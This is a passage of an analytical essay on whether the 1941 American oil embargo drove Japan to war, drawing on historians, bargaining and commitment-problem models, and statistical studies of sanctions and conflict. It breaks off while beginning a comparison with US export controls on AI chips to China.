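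Another problem with the back-door theory is that the pact did not oblige Germany to join a war that Japan had started. Hitler did decide to declare war if Japan attacked, but Roosevelt could not have counted on that in July. The oil quota he approved at the end of that month would also have been an odd choice if he wanted to provoke an attack. Trachtenberg admits that the evidence is largely circumstantial, and says this is what one should expect when leaders hide what they are doing. That is reasonable, but it also makes the theory very hard to disprove. On balance, Kaiser's explanation seems more likely.

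Trachtenberg's second claim doesn't depend on Roosevelt's motives. The United States was asking Japan to give up territory it already held, as well as to stop expanding. He thinks Washington could almost certainly have contained Japan without war if it had asked it only to stop expanding. Kaiser replies that by the autumn Japan had already chosen to advance. Plan B, Japan's November offer, partly supports both views. Japan would have left southern Indochina in exchange for oil, but the United States would also have had to stop helping China. A narrower American demand might have delayed war by some months, especially if Roosevelt had made it in August, before the Japanese military had set its timetable.

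### Could Japan have lived with the cutoff?

Neither government calculated what a long freeze would do to ordinary Japanese. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of Miller's book, *Bankrupting the Enemy*, he reviewed thirty-seven studies of Japan's shortages, but no American agency had worked out the effect on the whole economy. In a passage reposted by the website World News Research, Miller estimated how the Japanese would have lived after two or three years without dollars. He used a 500-page study of Japan's pre-war trade that American officials had written to help them plan the occupation. He concluded that the Japanese faced an economic disaster and that their standard of living might have fallen to that of India or China, but he conceded that his method was open to challenge.

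Japan's wartime record gives some idea of how well its economy could adapt. Okazaki and Okubo's figures are in millions of yen at 1934–36 prices.

| | 1940 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real imports | 5,474 | 2,445 | −55% |
| Real national output | 20,796 | 20,634 | −1% |

Japan lost more than half its imports, but its output hardly fell. The steel industry, for example, found substitutes for imported scrap. In 1939 more than half of Japan's scrap came from abroad, nearly all of it from the United States. After the American ban, steelmakers switched to pig iron, and the government collected scrap from public buildings, closed factories and eventually households. The domestic supply of scrap had more than doubled by 1943.

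But much of that output went to the war, so the Japanese were worse off than one would expect from the output figures. Private consumption fell as military spending rose, and people had been eating less since 1937. In a 1943 survey, children born in 1931 in industrial areas were growing more slowly than those born in 1924 had, though children in farming and fishing areas were not.

The war is an imperfect guide to how a peaceful Japan would have fared under a freeze. Wartime Japan could use oil and ores from the lands it had conquered, but it also spent enormous resources on fighting and lost much of its merchant fleet. These differences have opposite effects, so Miller's estimate could be too gloomy, but nobody can say by how much.

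Japan could probably have survived as a poorer country, making steel with ore from China and keeping its people on short rations. But it could not have kept its fleet at sea, because it had no substitute for oil in the way that pig iron could replace scrap. Its leaders thought much more about military power than about living standards. In their view, if Japan accepted the cutoff, within a year or two it would no longer be able to resist American demands, and the United States was already demanding that it leave China.

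### Would a smaller embargo have restrained Japan?

The partial embargoes before July 1941 did not get Japan out of China. The historian Akio Watanabe, whom Okazaki and Okubo cite, thinks these half-measures made American intentions harder to read and helped the hawks in Tokyo. The hawks could argue that Japan would cope with sanctions in the short run and become self-sufficient later by seizing Western colonies. The scrap metal ban of October 1940 strengthened the hardliners in both the army and navy.

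Japan did not attack the Dutch East Indies while it could still buy American oil. Roosevelt believed the oil was the reason. If he was right, the remaining trade gave Japan a reason not to go further, even though partial sanctions had failed to make it give anything up.

A reliable oil quota might have preserved that reason. It would have cost the United States very little. Miller found that California was producing more oil than it could ship, and producers there cut output in the autumn of 1941 partly because sales to Japan had stopped. A quota would also have slowed the fall in Japan's stocks, which were shrinking by roughly 4 million tons a year, the amount Tokyo asked for from the United States in late November. Supplying half that amount would have made the reserve last about four years instead of two. The military would still have seen its position weaken, but it would have had much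 less reason to insist on going to war in December.

A quota would not have ended the war in China, and Japan might have saved some of the oil for a later attack. Washington announced such a quota in August but then blocked the payments, so nobody knows how Japan would have responded if it had been able to buy the oil.

### What the embargo changed

The table gives rough judgements about the main alternatives.

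| What might have happened | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sales continue as in early 1941 | No attack on the United States in December 1941 | High |
| | Japan does not leave China | High |
| | Japan attacks the Soviet Union | Low; unlikely unless the Soviet army collapses |
| | Japan and the United States fight later | Low; perhaps an even chance |
| The United States delivers a limited quota | Any attack comes months later, if at all | Moderate |
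| The embargo stays, but Washington asks only for a halt to expansion | War is less likely in 1941 | Low to moderate |

The embargo was probably necessary for the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. That judgement is fairly safe because Japan's leaders explained their timetable at the time, and oil was central to it. Whether Japan would have attacked in 1942 or later without the embargo also depends on the fighting in the Soviet Union, how fast the United States rearmed and whether Congress would have gone to war for British and Dutch colonies. The embargo was not enough to cause the attack by itself, because Japan's leaders could have regained the oil by leaving China but chose to fight.

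## Why can the stronger state not simply promise to keep supply open?

Japan's leaders had little reason to rely on the United States' November 1941 offer to reopen trade, since it could always stop the oil again. Political scientists and economists have used game theory to study why such promises fail. Their models leave out most of what happened in 1941, but they help show which promises a weaker state can believe and when disbelief leads to war.

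### Why a bargain should exist

War hurts both sides, so two governments that can foresee its likely result should be able to agree on something similar without fighting. Fearon (1995) illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. A player with only a one-in-ten chance of winning would have to accept less than $30, but a peaceful split would still exist, so weakness alone does not cause war.

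Fearon finds two main reasons why governments might miss such a bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to hide them or to bluff. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew its forces were better than the Russians thought, but could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, in 1941 Acheson was confident that Japan would not attack, and Japan could not correct him by describing its plan for Pearl Harbor, because the raid depended on surprise.

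The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to take advantage of this, but once it is stronger it will want to ask for more, and no court can hold it to its promise. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Suzuki expressed the same fear when he warned the Emperor on 5 November.

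### How much a rising state can promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a change in power has to be before promises fail. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting now. The rising state can give up everything in dispute this year and promise a share in later years. But the rival won't believe a promise to accept less in those years than the rising state could then get by going to war. If the believable part of the offer is worth less than fighting now, the rival attacks.

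When both states value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition implies that bargaining fails if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of it, the rise must be more than 25 percentage points. Powell emphasises large and rapid shifts, but Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that a slow and persistent shift can also cause a war, sometimes after a delay.

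This theory partly explains why Japan attacked while its economy was catching up. In the theory, the chance of winning a war is what matters, and Japan's chance was falling in the autumn of 1941. The United States would have had to promise not to use its stronger position in 1943 to demand more, and it had no way to make that promise binding.

Attacks by very weak states are harder to explain by decline. If a state has a 10% chance of winning, that chance can fall by at most ten percentage points, however fast the state declines. By Powell's rule, it would attack only if war destroyed less than about 9% of what was at stake, and Japan's leaders did not expect war to destroy so little. They may have thought their chance of a tolerable settlement was much higher than 10%. If they did not, something besides decline must have made peace look bad.

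Powell's account also takes the shift in power as given. But the United States could have slowed the shift in 1941 by selling oil, so we need to know why a stronger state would hold a weaker one back.

### What the weaker state expects to keep

Monteiro and Debs try to answer this by dropping Fearon and Powell's assumption that the thing in dispute has a fixed size. In their game, the states dispute the output of the weaker state, the "challenger", which depends on how much that state invests. The stronger state, the "hegemon", controls access to the world economy and can use tariffs or sanctions to take some of that output. If the challenger expects to lose much of what it produces, it will invest too little. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

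In each period of the game, the two states move in this order:

1. The challenger decides how much to invest, and produces its output.
2. The hegemon offers the challenger a share of the output or declares war.
3. The challenger accepts the offer or fights.
4. If the challenger has accepted, the hegemon may still extract more, up to a limit.

In the last move, the hegemon can break its promise by taking back part of a generous offer. If the two states fight instead, the winner takes all the output from then on, and both suffer losses from the war in every period.

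The simplest version of the model has two periods and is easiest to solve from the end. In the second period, the hegemon has no future to protect, so it extracts as much as it can. The challenger rejects any offer that would leave it with less than it could expect from war, so the hegemon offers just enough to avoid a fight. The challenger's share of each extra unit it produces therefore equals its chance of winning, and a challenger with a 20% chance keeps only 20%. The challenger expects this, so it stops investing when its share of the extra output no longer covers the cost.

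Suppose that investing *I* units produces 20√*I* units of output, for a net output of 20√*I* − *I*. A state that kept everything would invest 100 units and produce 200, for a net output of 100, which is the best possible, or "first-best", result. The table shows what happens when the challenger expects to keep less. The last column assumes a discount factor of 0.9, meaning a unit in the second period is worth 0.9 units in the first.

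| Challenger's chance of winning | Investment | Output | Net output under peace | Net output lost under peace | War if combined costs per period are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 160 | 96 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 120 | 84 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 80 | 64 | 36 | 17.1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 36 | 64 | 30.3 |

If the challenger has a 0.6 chance of winning, peace lowers the two states' combined net output by 16 units in the second period, which is worth 14.4 units in the first. Going to war in the first period would avoid that loss, because the winner would keep everything and invest the full 100 units. But the two states would bear the costs of war in both periods, which together are worth 1.9 times one period's costs. They can therefore find a bargain that satisfies both if their combined costs of war are above about 7.6 units per period (14.4 divided by 1.9), but not if they are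 lower.

Monteiro and Debs conclude that peace holds only if the output lost under peace is smaller than the losses from war, after adjusting for when each occurs. War is more likely when the challenger is weak, because a weak challenger cannot use the threat of fighting to get a good share, so it produces little. If the challenger's chance of winning is 0.2, the losses from war must be four times as large to keep the peace as when its chance is 0.6.

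Only the challenger's chance in the second period affects this result. A challenger whose chance will rise from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same threshold as one whose chance will fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Monteiro and Debs use this to explain why Japan could go to war while its economy was catching up. Japan would still be weak for years, and the United States would still control what it needed to grow.

### How well the game fits Japan

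The result depends heavily on what the hegemon gains by winning. In the game, a victorious hegemon takes over the challenger's economy, invests the full amount and keeps the output. If it instead got nothing from that economy after the war, the 100 units would be produced only if the challenger won. If the challenger had a 0.2 chance of winning, war would yield an average of 20 units in the second period, while peace would yield 36. With a 0.6 chance, the figures would be 60 and 84. In this example, war would yield less than peace even if the fighting cost nothing, so a bargain would always exist.

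The same assumption affects which state wants to fight. Monteiro and Debs say that either side may declare war once no bargain is possible. If the challenger's chance of winning is 0.2 in both periods and each side loses one unit per period by going to war, the challenger would keep the peace in return for about 21 of the 40 units it produces in the first period. The hegemon can expect about 102 units from war over the two periods, but at most about 70 from peace, even if it takes all 40, so it would rather fight. In 1941 the United States did not plan to take Japan's output, and its military chiefs wanted no war in the Pacific.

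The hold-up problem is also hard to find in Japan's record. According to Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, Japanese industrial output grew by 6.7% a year between 1920 and 1938, while American output grew by 1.2%, partly because of the Depression. Japan was building heavy industry as fast as it could, even though it depended on American materials. After the freeze, it had trouble getting oil and dollars, which is different from choosing not to invest because another state would take the profit. A hegemon that wants a share of the challenger's output also has a reason to let it produce a lot. But the United States took no share of Japan's output when it blocked oil payments, and American producers lost sales.

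In Monteiro and Debs's fuller version, which comes closer to 1941, the challenger's military strength depends partly on what it consumed earlier, so the hegemon can weaken the challenger by taking more. This resembles the American fear that resources from Southeast Asia would make Japan stronger and might help it finish off the Soviet Union. But the proof for this version requires the challenger's chance of winning to stay above a limit set by the output function. For the square-root function used here, the limit is one half, so the fuller version does not cover the rows for 0.4 and 0.2. The limit is lower when returns to investment diminish faster, but the result about weak challengers is still less general than it first appears.

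The part of the theory most useful for understanding an oil supplier's promise covers states that deal with each other indefinitely. Such states can sometimes keep a fully efficient peace, in which the hegemon does not interfere and the challenger invests the efficient amount. According to Monteiro and Debs, patient states can do this only if breaking the promise would barely change the military balance. With the output function above, an efficient peace requires combined war costs of at least 5 units per period if one round of interference would cut the challenger's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and at least 20 units if it would cut that chance by 20 points.

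Some supplies seem much easier to promise credibly than others, and oil was probably the hardest for the United States. The more a cutoff would weaken the buyer militarily, the more the supplier gains from breaking its word, and the less the buyer can trust the promise. If the United States had stopped selling cotton, Japan would have been poorer but its fleet could still have fought. Without American oil, the fleet would eventually have been unable to leave port.

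In the game, each government is a single player who knows the odds, but neither government fit that description in 1941. The Japanese army would not leave China, and Roosevelt did not fully control his own asset freeze. Monteiro and Debs give a good reason why Tokyo would distrust an American offer, but their account of why war then looked better than peace is less convincing. Japan's shrinking ability to fight and its leaders' hope that the United States would tire and settle explain that better.

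### Fear of a wartime blockade

Bonfatti and O'Rourke explain the weaker state's fears differently. Their model has a leading industrial country, a "follower" that is catching up, and a third region that supplies raw materials. The follower's industry grows quickly, but so does its need for imports. If imports can continue during a war, growth makes the follower stronger. The leader may then attack to stop its rise, as in the usual theory of preventive war, but the follower never attacks first.

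The prediction changes if the leader can blockade the follower during a war. A blockaded army can use only the raw materials available at home, so the follower may become weaker as its economy grows. In the model, its chance of winning then depends on the square root of the product of its industrial strength relative to the leader and its domestic supply of raw materials. Suppose its relative industrial strength rises by 20% while its raw materials fall 30% behind general economic growth. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.7 gives 0.84, whose square root is about 0.92, so a 30% chance of winning would fall to about 27.5%.

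The follower can also have a reason to attack even if its chance of winning stays the same. As it grows more dependent on imports, a blockade would do more damage to ordinary consumption, so a war next year would harm it more than a war today.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Japan fits their model better than any other case. Just before the war, Japan produced only 17% of the iron ore and 41% of the aluminium it used, and it imported all its nickel and bauxite. Its planners estimated that if Japan took Southeast Asia as well as Manchuria and China, it would be self-sufficient in all the major materials except nickel. Between 1931 and 1941, Japan acted much like the follower in an extension of the model, which attacks the resource-rich region first, sometimes knowing that this will bring in the leader.

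The model still fits Japan's case only roughly. The extension assumes that conquest uses no resources, whereas the war in China consumed huge resources and made Japan need more Western imports. Bonfatti and O'Rourke also leave out peacetime cutoffs, on the grounds that a blockade could itself be an act of war. Their model therefore explains Japan's desire for an empire better than it explains the effect of the freeze. They acknowledge that no single mechanism can account for the war.

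A promise of peacetime supply can be inadequate even if the buyer believes it. Japan's total-war planners wanted the country to be able to survive a long war. An American promise to sell oil in peacetime would not have helped with that, since nobody expected the United States to go on selling oil to an enemy.

A supplier can deliver what it promised and still be attacked, as the Soviet Union was in 1941. In 1940 it supplied 34% of Germany's oil, 74% of its imported phosphates and 67% of its imported asbestos, and the goods were still arriving when Germany invaded. Bonfatti and O'Rourke write that Hitler wanted to seize these resources so that he could rival Britain and the United States, rather than keep buying them from a communist enemy. His racial and ideological aims were at least as important, so the invasion is not a clean test of whether dependence on a supplier leads to attack.

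The same concern could apply to China today. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (2017), a University of Nottingham summary of the research, suggests that China may feel increasingly vulnerable as long as the United States controls the narrow sea passages that Chinese imports go through.

### When sanctions prevent a war

McCormack and Pascoe (2017) argue in *Sanctions and Preventive War* that restricting trade with a rival can sometimes keep the peace, despite the risks described above. If a rival is growing stronger quickly, a state may be tempted to attack before it is too late. Sanctions offer an alternative because they slow the rival's rise, so the state has less reason to fight now.

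Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* summarises a model in which sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them. Weak sanctions leave the military balance almost unchanged, so they do not remove the danger of war. Moderate sanctions greatly reduce that danger. Crushing sanctions can lead the target to arm quickly or attack before the sanctions take full effect.

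Powell's rule shows why the middle might be safest. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will have a 70% chance next year, a shift of 30 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, any shift of more than 25 points leads to war.

| Target's chance next year, after sanctions | Change from 40% | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 65% | Rises by more than 25 points | The rival attacks to stop its rise |
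| Between 15% and 65% | 25 points or less either way | A bargain is possible |
| Below 15% | Falls by more than 25 points | The target attacks before it weakens |

This is only an illustration, and it ignores the economic damage, but it shows how the same commitment problem can affect either state. When sanctions are weak, the target cannot credibly promise restraint once it is strong, but when they are crushing, the state that imposed them is the one that cannot make credible promises.

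McCormack and Pascoe also argue that we should not judge sanctions only by whether they improve the position of the state that imposes them. Sanctions may have worked even if they only kept things as they were, when the alternative was a war or a much stronger enemy. This is reasonable, but it makes success difficult to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the sanctions.

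One of their cases is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's armed forces relied on Western equipment and had expanded rapidly beforehand. According to Peace Science Digest, only 12 of Iran's 500 helicopters still worked by the end of the war, and Iran had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered. Iran did not attack the countries that had cut it off. But it was already fighting Iraq and could hardly have fought another enemy, so its restraint is weak evidence that the sanctions were the right strength.

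The 1941 freeze looks much more like a crushing sanction than a moderate one, since Japan attacked before its navy ran out of fuel. The quota that Washington announced but never delivered would have been closer to a moderate sanction. The United States also had less need to weaken Japan than a state in the model would, because American rearmament was already shifting the balance in its favour. Even if Roosevelt wanted to protect the Soviet Union, as Copeland argues, he probably did not need to stop all the oil to keep Japan from getting stronger.

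### What might make a promise believable

The stronger state could make its promise more believable by giving up its ability to break it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that it may be willing to surrender its power to blockade if the weaker state's dependence is growing quickly and the weaker state is not catching up too fast. This weakens the stronger state, but it may avoid a war. If the weaker state is catching up very fast, however, the stronger state will never do it, because it may itself soon want to fight. Before 1914, Britain would not consider giving up its naval supremacy over a rapidly growing Germany.

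The United States could have delivered several years' worth of oil in advance, so that Japan would not have had to trust American promises for some time. But the same oil would have let Japan fight longer against China, the Soviet Union or the United States. Any stockpile large enough to remove Japan's fear of a cutoff would also have removed much of the American influence over what Japan did next.

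A gradual exchange would have been less risky. Powell, building on earlier work by Fearon, shows that states can bargain peacefully even over things that make them stronger, such as territory, as long as no single step changes the balance too much. Japan could have withdrawn some troops each month in return for the next shipment of oil. If either side had cheated, the other would have lost only what it gave up in that step. The three-month deal that Hull dropped in November was partly an exchange of this kind. A gradual exchange would have had a better chance in August, because by November Japan no longer had time for many small steps.

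Monteiro and Debs argue that institutions such as the World Trade Organization can also reduce the risk of war, by making it harder for a powerful state to single out one country for punishment. They add in a footnote that an institution makes the hold-up problem worse if it instead helps the powerful state coordinate with others to exclude a country. They note that this goes against the usual view of institutions, and leave the question for later research.

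Both effects appear in the history of the embargo. The commercial treaty of 1911 restrained the United States only weakly, because the United States could leave it with six months' notice. In 1941, American coordination with Britain and the Dutch helped to exclude Japan.

If Lehmann is right that the United States deliberately built up Japan's dependence, Japan had even more reason to doubt that the Americans would ever give up their control over the oil. Even a binding American promise would not have secured Japan's supplies, because Britain and the Netherlands would have had to make one too.

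## How often do cutoffs lead to fighting?

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that more than 400 sanctions cases were active by mid-2022, an all-time high. Wars between states are rare, so very few of those cases can have led the target to start one. But most sanctions are far milder than the freeze of 1941, and some only ban arms sales or restrict travel, so this low rate is weak evidence about complete cutoffs. Copeland's 40 case periods are also a poor guide to frequency, since almost all of them contain a crisis.

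Statistical studies find that sanctions and military force tend to occur together. But they mostly count force used against the sanctioned state, whereas in 1941 the sanctioned state, Japan, was the attacker.

### Sanctions that come before force

Researchers usually count "militarized interstate disputes", which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, used data for 1948 to 1998 and found that military force became significantly more likely after a sanction. Democracies that imposed sanctions were especially likely to end up in a dispute. They think this is because democratic leaders spare their own voters by choosing sanctions that cost their country little, so the target concludes that they are not serious and refuses to give in. The leaders then turn to force because they have taken a public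 stand and would look weak if they dropped it.

The 1941 freeze also cost the United States little, but Japan's leaders did not see it as a sign of weakness. They expected the Americans to fight and struck first.

In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) thinks sanctions are a sign of determination. In his account, a government that cares enough about a dispute begins with threats, moves on to sanctions and uses force if those fail. In 183 (29%) of the 639 sanctions cases he counted between 1971 and 2000, the state that imposed the sanctions started a military dispute with the target within a year. The pattern changed after the Cold War.

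| | 1971–89 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| New sanctions per year | 10.4 | 40.1 |
| Share of sanctions that came before a dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Share of disputes that came after a sanction | 10% | 40% |

The share in the second row fell because governments were imposing sanctions almost four times as often, presumably in many quarrels that they would never have fought over. Sanctions did not lead to fewer disputes. About 93 sanctions came before a dispute in each period, although the second period was eight years shorter.

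Sanctions may also encourage attacks by countries that did not join them. In *Sanctioning violence*, Peterson and Drury (2011) studied pairs of countries from 1914 to 2000 and found that states under sanctions were more likely to face military disputes started by such countries. They argue that sanctions make it more acceptable for others to use force against the target.

### The selection problem

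In 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, and a few months later an American-led coalition attacked it. Both were responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so the sanctions did not cause the war. Governments impose sanctions mainly where there is already a serious quarrel, so fighting would be more common there even if sanctions had no effect. Felbermayr and colleagues say that empirical studies have largely ignored this selection problem.

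A rough calculation from Venteicher's sample sizes puts the chance of a new dispute between two countries without sanctions at about 0.6% a year. That is far below 29%, even allowing for sanctions that lasted years and so left more time for a dispute to start. But most of the gap disappeared when he adjusted for the two countries' power, distance, alliances, trade and type of government. For the 1990s, he estimated that a sanction raised the odds of a dispute in the following year by about 30%, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nearly 70%. For 1971 to 1989, his estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

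American sanctions were a stronger warning sign, nearly quadrupling the odds of a dispute in the earlier period and nearly tripling them in the later one. Venteicher did not adjust directly for how bitter a quarrel already was, so all these estimates may be too high.

Later statistical work uses data on sanctions and conflicts from 1945 to 2001 to estimate how each affects the other. One version estimates both effects together. Another first predicts which countries will be involved in sanctions, then uses those predictions to explain the conflicts. This work found that sanctions and conflict each made the other more likely. The method works well only if some factor affects whether states impose sanctions but not whether they fight, and such a factor is hard to think of.

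Selection also happens earlier, when governments threaten sanctions. Venteicher's data include 554 threats. Targets gave in to 136 of them. The threatening governments carried out 300 and did not act on the other 118. Governments willing to concede had often done so before sanctions began, so those that were sanctioned were unusually stubborn.

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, offers a reason for this stubbornness. In his model, both governments think ahead to later disputes. A government that expects many more disputes with a rival is more willing to impose sanctions, even expensive ones, but a target that expects more disputes concedes less. Suppose sanctions would do the target 10 units of harm and giving in would do 6. The target should give in if it expects no further demands. But if it thinks there is an 80% chance that giving in will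 lead to a second demand of the same size, the expected harm from giving in rises to 10.8, and it does better to hold out.

Japan's leaders reasoned similarly, fearing that leaving China would bring a demand for Manchuria. Drezner's statistical tests strongly supported his predictions, but the tests concerned concessions, not attacks. If he is right, governments are most willing to use sanctions against rivals, who are the least likely to yield and the most likely to end up in a war for reasons other than the sanctions.

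### Ukraine's trade with Russia

Another way to estimate the risk is to model a single case in detail, as *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) does for Russia and Ukraine between 1995 and 2021. In the paper's model, the two governments can settle a dispute with a payment, usually made by the country with more to lose from war. As in Fearon's account of private information, each government misstates how much it would lose from war, so talks sometimes fail. The chance of peace is (*R* + *U*)²/*η*², up to a maximum of 1, where *R* and *U* are the consumption that Russia and Ukraine would each lose by going to war and *η* measures the uncertainty in the talks. If either country has less to lose, war becomes more likely.

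After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. In the model, this cut Ukraine's losses in a war by nearly two percentage points of its consumption, but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points, to about 6% in 2021. Because a war would have hurt Ukraine less, it would have conceded less in talks, so Russia had less to gain from peace.

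The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Mayer and colleagues assume that peace was certain in 1995, so a 6% chance of war requires the two countries' combined cost of war to have fallen by only about 3% since then (0.97² is about 0.94). In the model, the risk was still 1% or less in 2014, the year Russia took Crimea. The estimated costs of war, 31% of GDP for Ukraine and 0.16% for Russia, come from the war itself, so the Russian leaders who planned the invasion did not have them.

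The model gives opposite results for threatening sanctions and for imposing them unconditionally. If Western governments had credibly announced in 2021 that an invasion would trigger the sanctions they went on to adopt in 2022, the chance of peace would have risen from 94% to 97.5%. The larger package of 2024 would have raised it to nearly 100%. But if they had imposed sanctions whatever Russia did, the chance of peace would have fallen slightly, because Russia would already have lost some of the trade that a war would cost it. (McCormack and Pascoe, by contrast, argued in 2017 that the sanctions over Crimea had probably kept Russia from going further.)

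The 1941 freeze was closer to an unconditional sanction. Until July, Japan knew that attacking the Dutch East Indies would probably end its supply of American oil. By September that supply had already stopped, so Japan had much less trade left to lose by attacking.

### Fear of blockade between the wars

The fear of a cutoff can lead to aggression before any cutoff happens. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that this fear helped bring about the Second World War. The fear went back to the British-led blockade of 1914–18, which killed 300,000 to 400,000 civilians in Germany and Austria-Hungary and about as many in the Ottoman provinces of the Middle East, according to a review published by the CIA. After the war, the League of Nations threatened to use the same weapon against aggressors. Germany, Italy and Japan tried to protect themselves by becoming self-sufficient.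 One way to do that was to conquer neighbours rich in resources, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*.

The League's main test came in 1935, when it imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions did not reverse the invasion. Kavakli writes in *Sanctions and Conflict* that Germany and Japan took them as a warning and redoubled their efforts to become less vulnerable.

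The threat worked on some weaker countries. According to Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism*, Mulder counts Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s and Franco's Spain in the late 1930s as successes. Harrison's *Key issues in economic warfare* also finds that the threat worked on smaller powers but failed on Italy and Japan. A small country had little hope of conquering the resources it might lose, so backing down was usually its best choice.

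Mulder's argument fits Japan fairly well, but the sanctions on Italy can explain only a small part of Japanese policy. Kanji Ishihara had been studying how Japan could withstand a blockade since the 1920s, and Japan seized Manchuria four years before the League acted against Italy. Fear of blockade is also hard to separate from a desire for empire. In *Author's Response*, Mulder notes that the effect of economic war on German plans for self-sufficiency could change quickly as Germany's likely opponents changed.

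Historians also have few cases to go on. Harrison (2023) estimates that at least 80% of what we think we know about economic warfare comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945. Germany may have been unusual in both its aims and its fears.

### Forty years of technology controls

The Soviet Union faced Western export controls for most of the Cold War and never attacked the countries that imposed them. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which eventually included Japan and most of NATO. It met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom had no founding treaty and lasted until 1994.

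The controls probably slowed the Soviet Union down, but not by much. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons, cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of export controls that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA later found that the Soviet Union was catching up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for military purposes. The Soviet Union got around the controls by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. In 1987 American analysts discovered that it had built much quieter submarine propellers, and investigators found that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold it advanced milling machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the technology gap mainly to the Soviet economy, which was bad at using new technology even when it was available.

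CoCom mostly withheld technology that the Soviet Union had not come to rely on, so the controls imposed few of the adjustment costs that Copeland emphasises. They left the Soviet Union poorer than it could have been, but did not force it to rebuild its economy after a sudden loss.

The controls also gave Soviet leaders no deadline. Their armed forces could still fight without the latest Western computers, and the country could hope to copy or steal some of what it lacked. Japan's navy, by contrast, had about eighteen months of fuel. The Soviet Union also had nowhere it could easily seize what it was missing. An invasion of Western Europe might have captured some factories, but it would have risked nuclear war.

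Because all these differences were present together, the case cannot tell us which one kept the peace. Nuclear weapons alone might have been enough.

### What sets the violent cases apart

The table compares the 1941 embargo with three cutoffs that did not lead the target to attack its former suppliers.

| Target | What it lost or could not buy | Other sources | Could it seize a replacement? | Did it attack those suppliers? |
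|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Most of its imported oil, within weeks | Almost none | Yes, in the Dutch East Indies | Yes |
| Soviet bloc, 1949–91 | Advanced Western technology | Its own industry, smuggling and spying | Only by risking nuclear war | No |
| Iran, 1980s | Western arms and spare parts | Few | No | No, but it was already fighting Iraq |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Trade with the United States | The Soviet Union | No | No |

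Iran's armed forces depended on imports, as Japan's did, and deteriorated badly without them. But Iran had no nearby source of helicopter parts to conquer, while Japan could reach the Dutch oilfields. Nicaragua had less reason to fight because Soviet supplies replaced the important goods it had once bought from the United States. The United States, not Nicaragua, escalated by paying and training rebels.

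A target's threats are a poor guide to whether it will fight. In April 2009 North Korea said it would treat any sanctions over its rocket launch as a declaration of war, but it did not start a war when the sanctions continued.

A cutoff seems most likely to lead to a preventive attack when it quickly weakens the target's armed forces and the target can seize a substitute. The danger is greater if no other supplier will step in, or if the target expects that giving in will only lead to more demands. Japan faced all these conditions in 1941.

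Whether the target can seize a substitute is probably the most important factor. It helps explain why the interwar threat of blockade restrained Greece and Yugoslavia but not Japan, and why a severe loss of military supplies did not lead Iran to attack its former suppliers. Speed matters too, because a state that weakens slowly has time to find other suppliers or wait for a change of government abroad. But these conclusions rest on a handful of cases. The statistical studies do not record whether a target could have seized what it lost, so nobody knows how many states have been in Japan's position and did not attack.

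## Are controls on AI chips and models comparable to the oil embargo?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and China has not responded with force. Some commentators still see the controls as a new oil embargo, with Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips, in place of the Dutch East Indies. The comparison fails on the point that mattered most in 1941, because a shortage of AI chips would not stop China's armed forces from fighting. The two cases are more alike in what each country could expect from its supplier in future.

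### What the United States withholds

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of the best of these chips and of the equipment for making them. According to Pottinger in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, American firms needed a licence to supply Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and the government would normally refuse it. The rules also limited the work Americans could do for Chinese makers of advanced chips.

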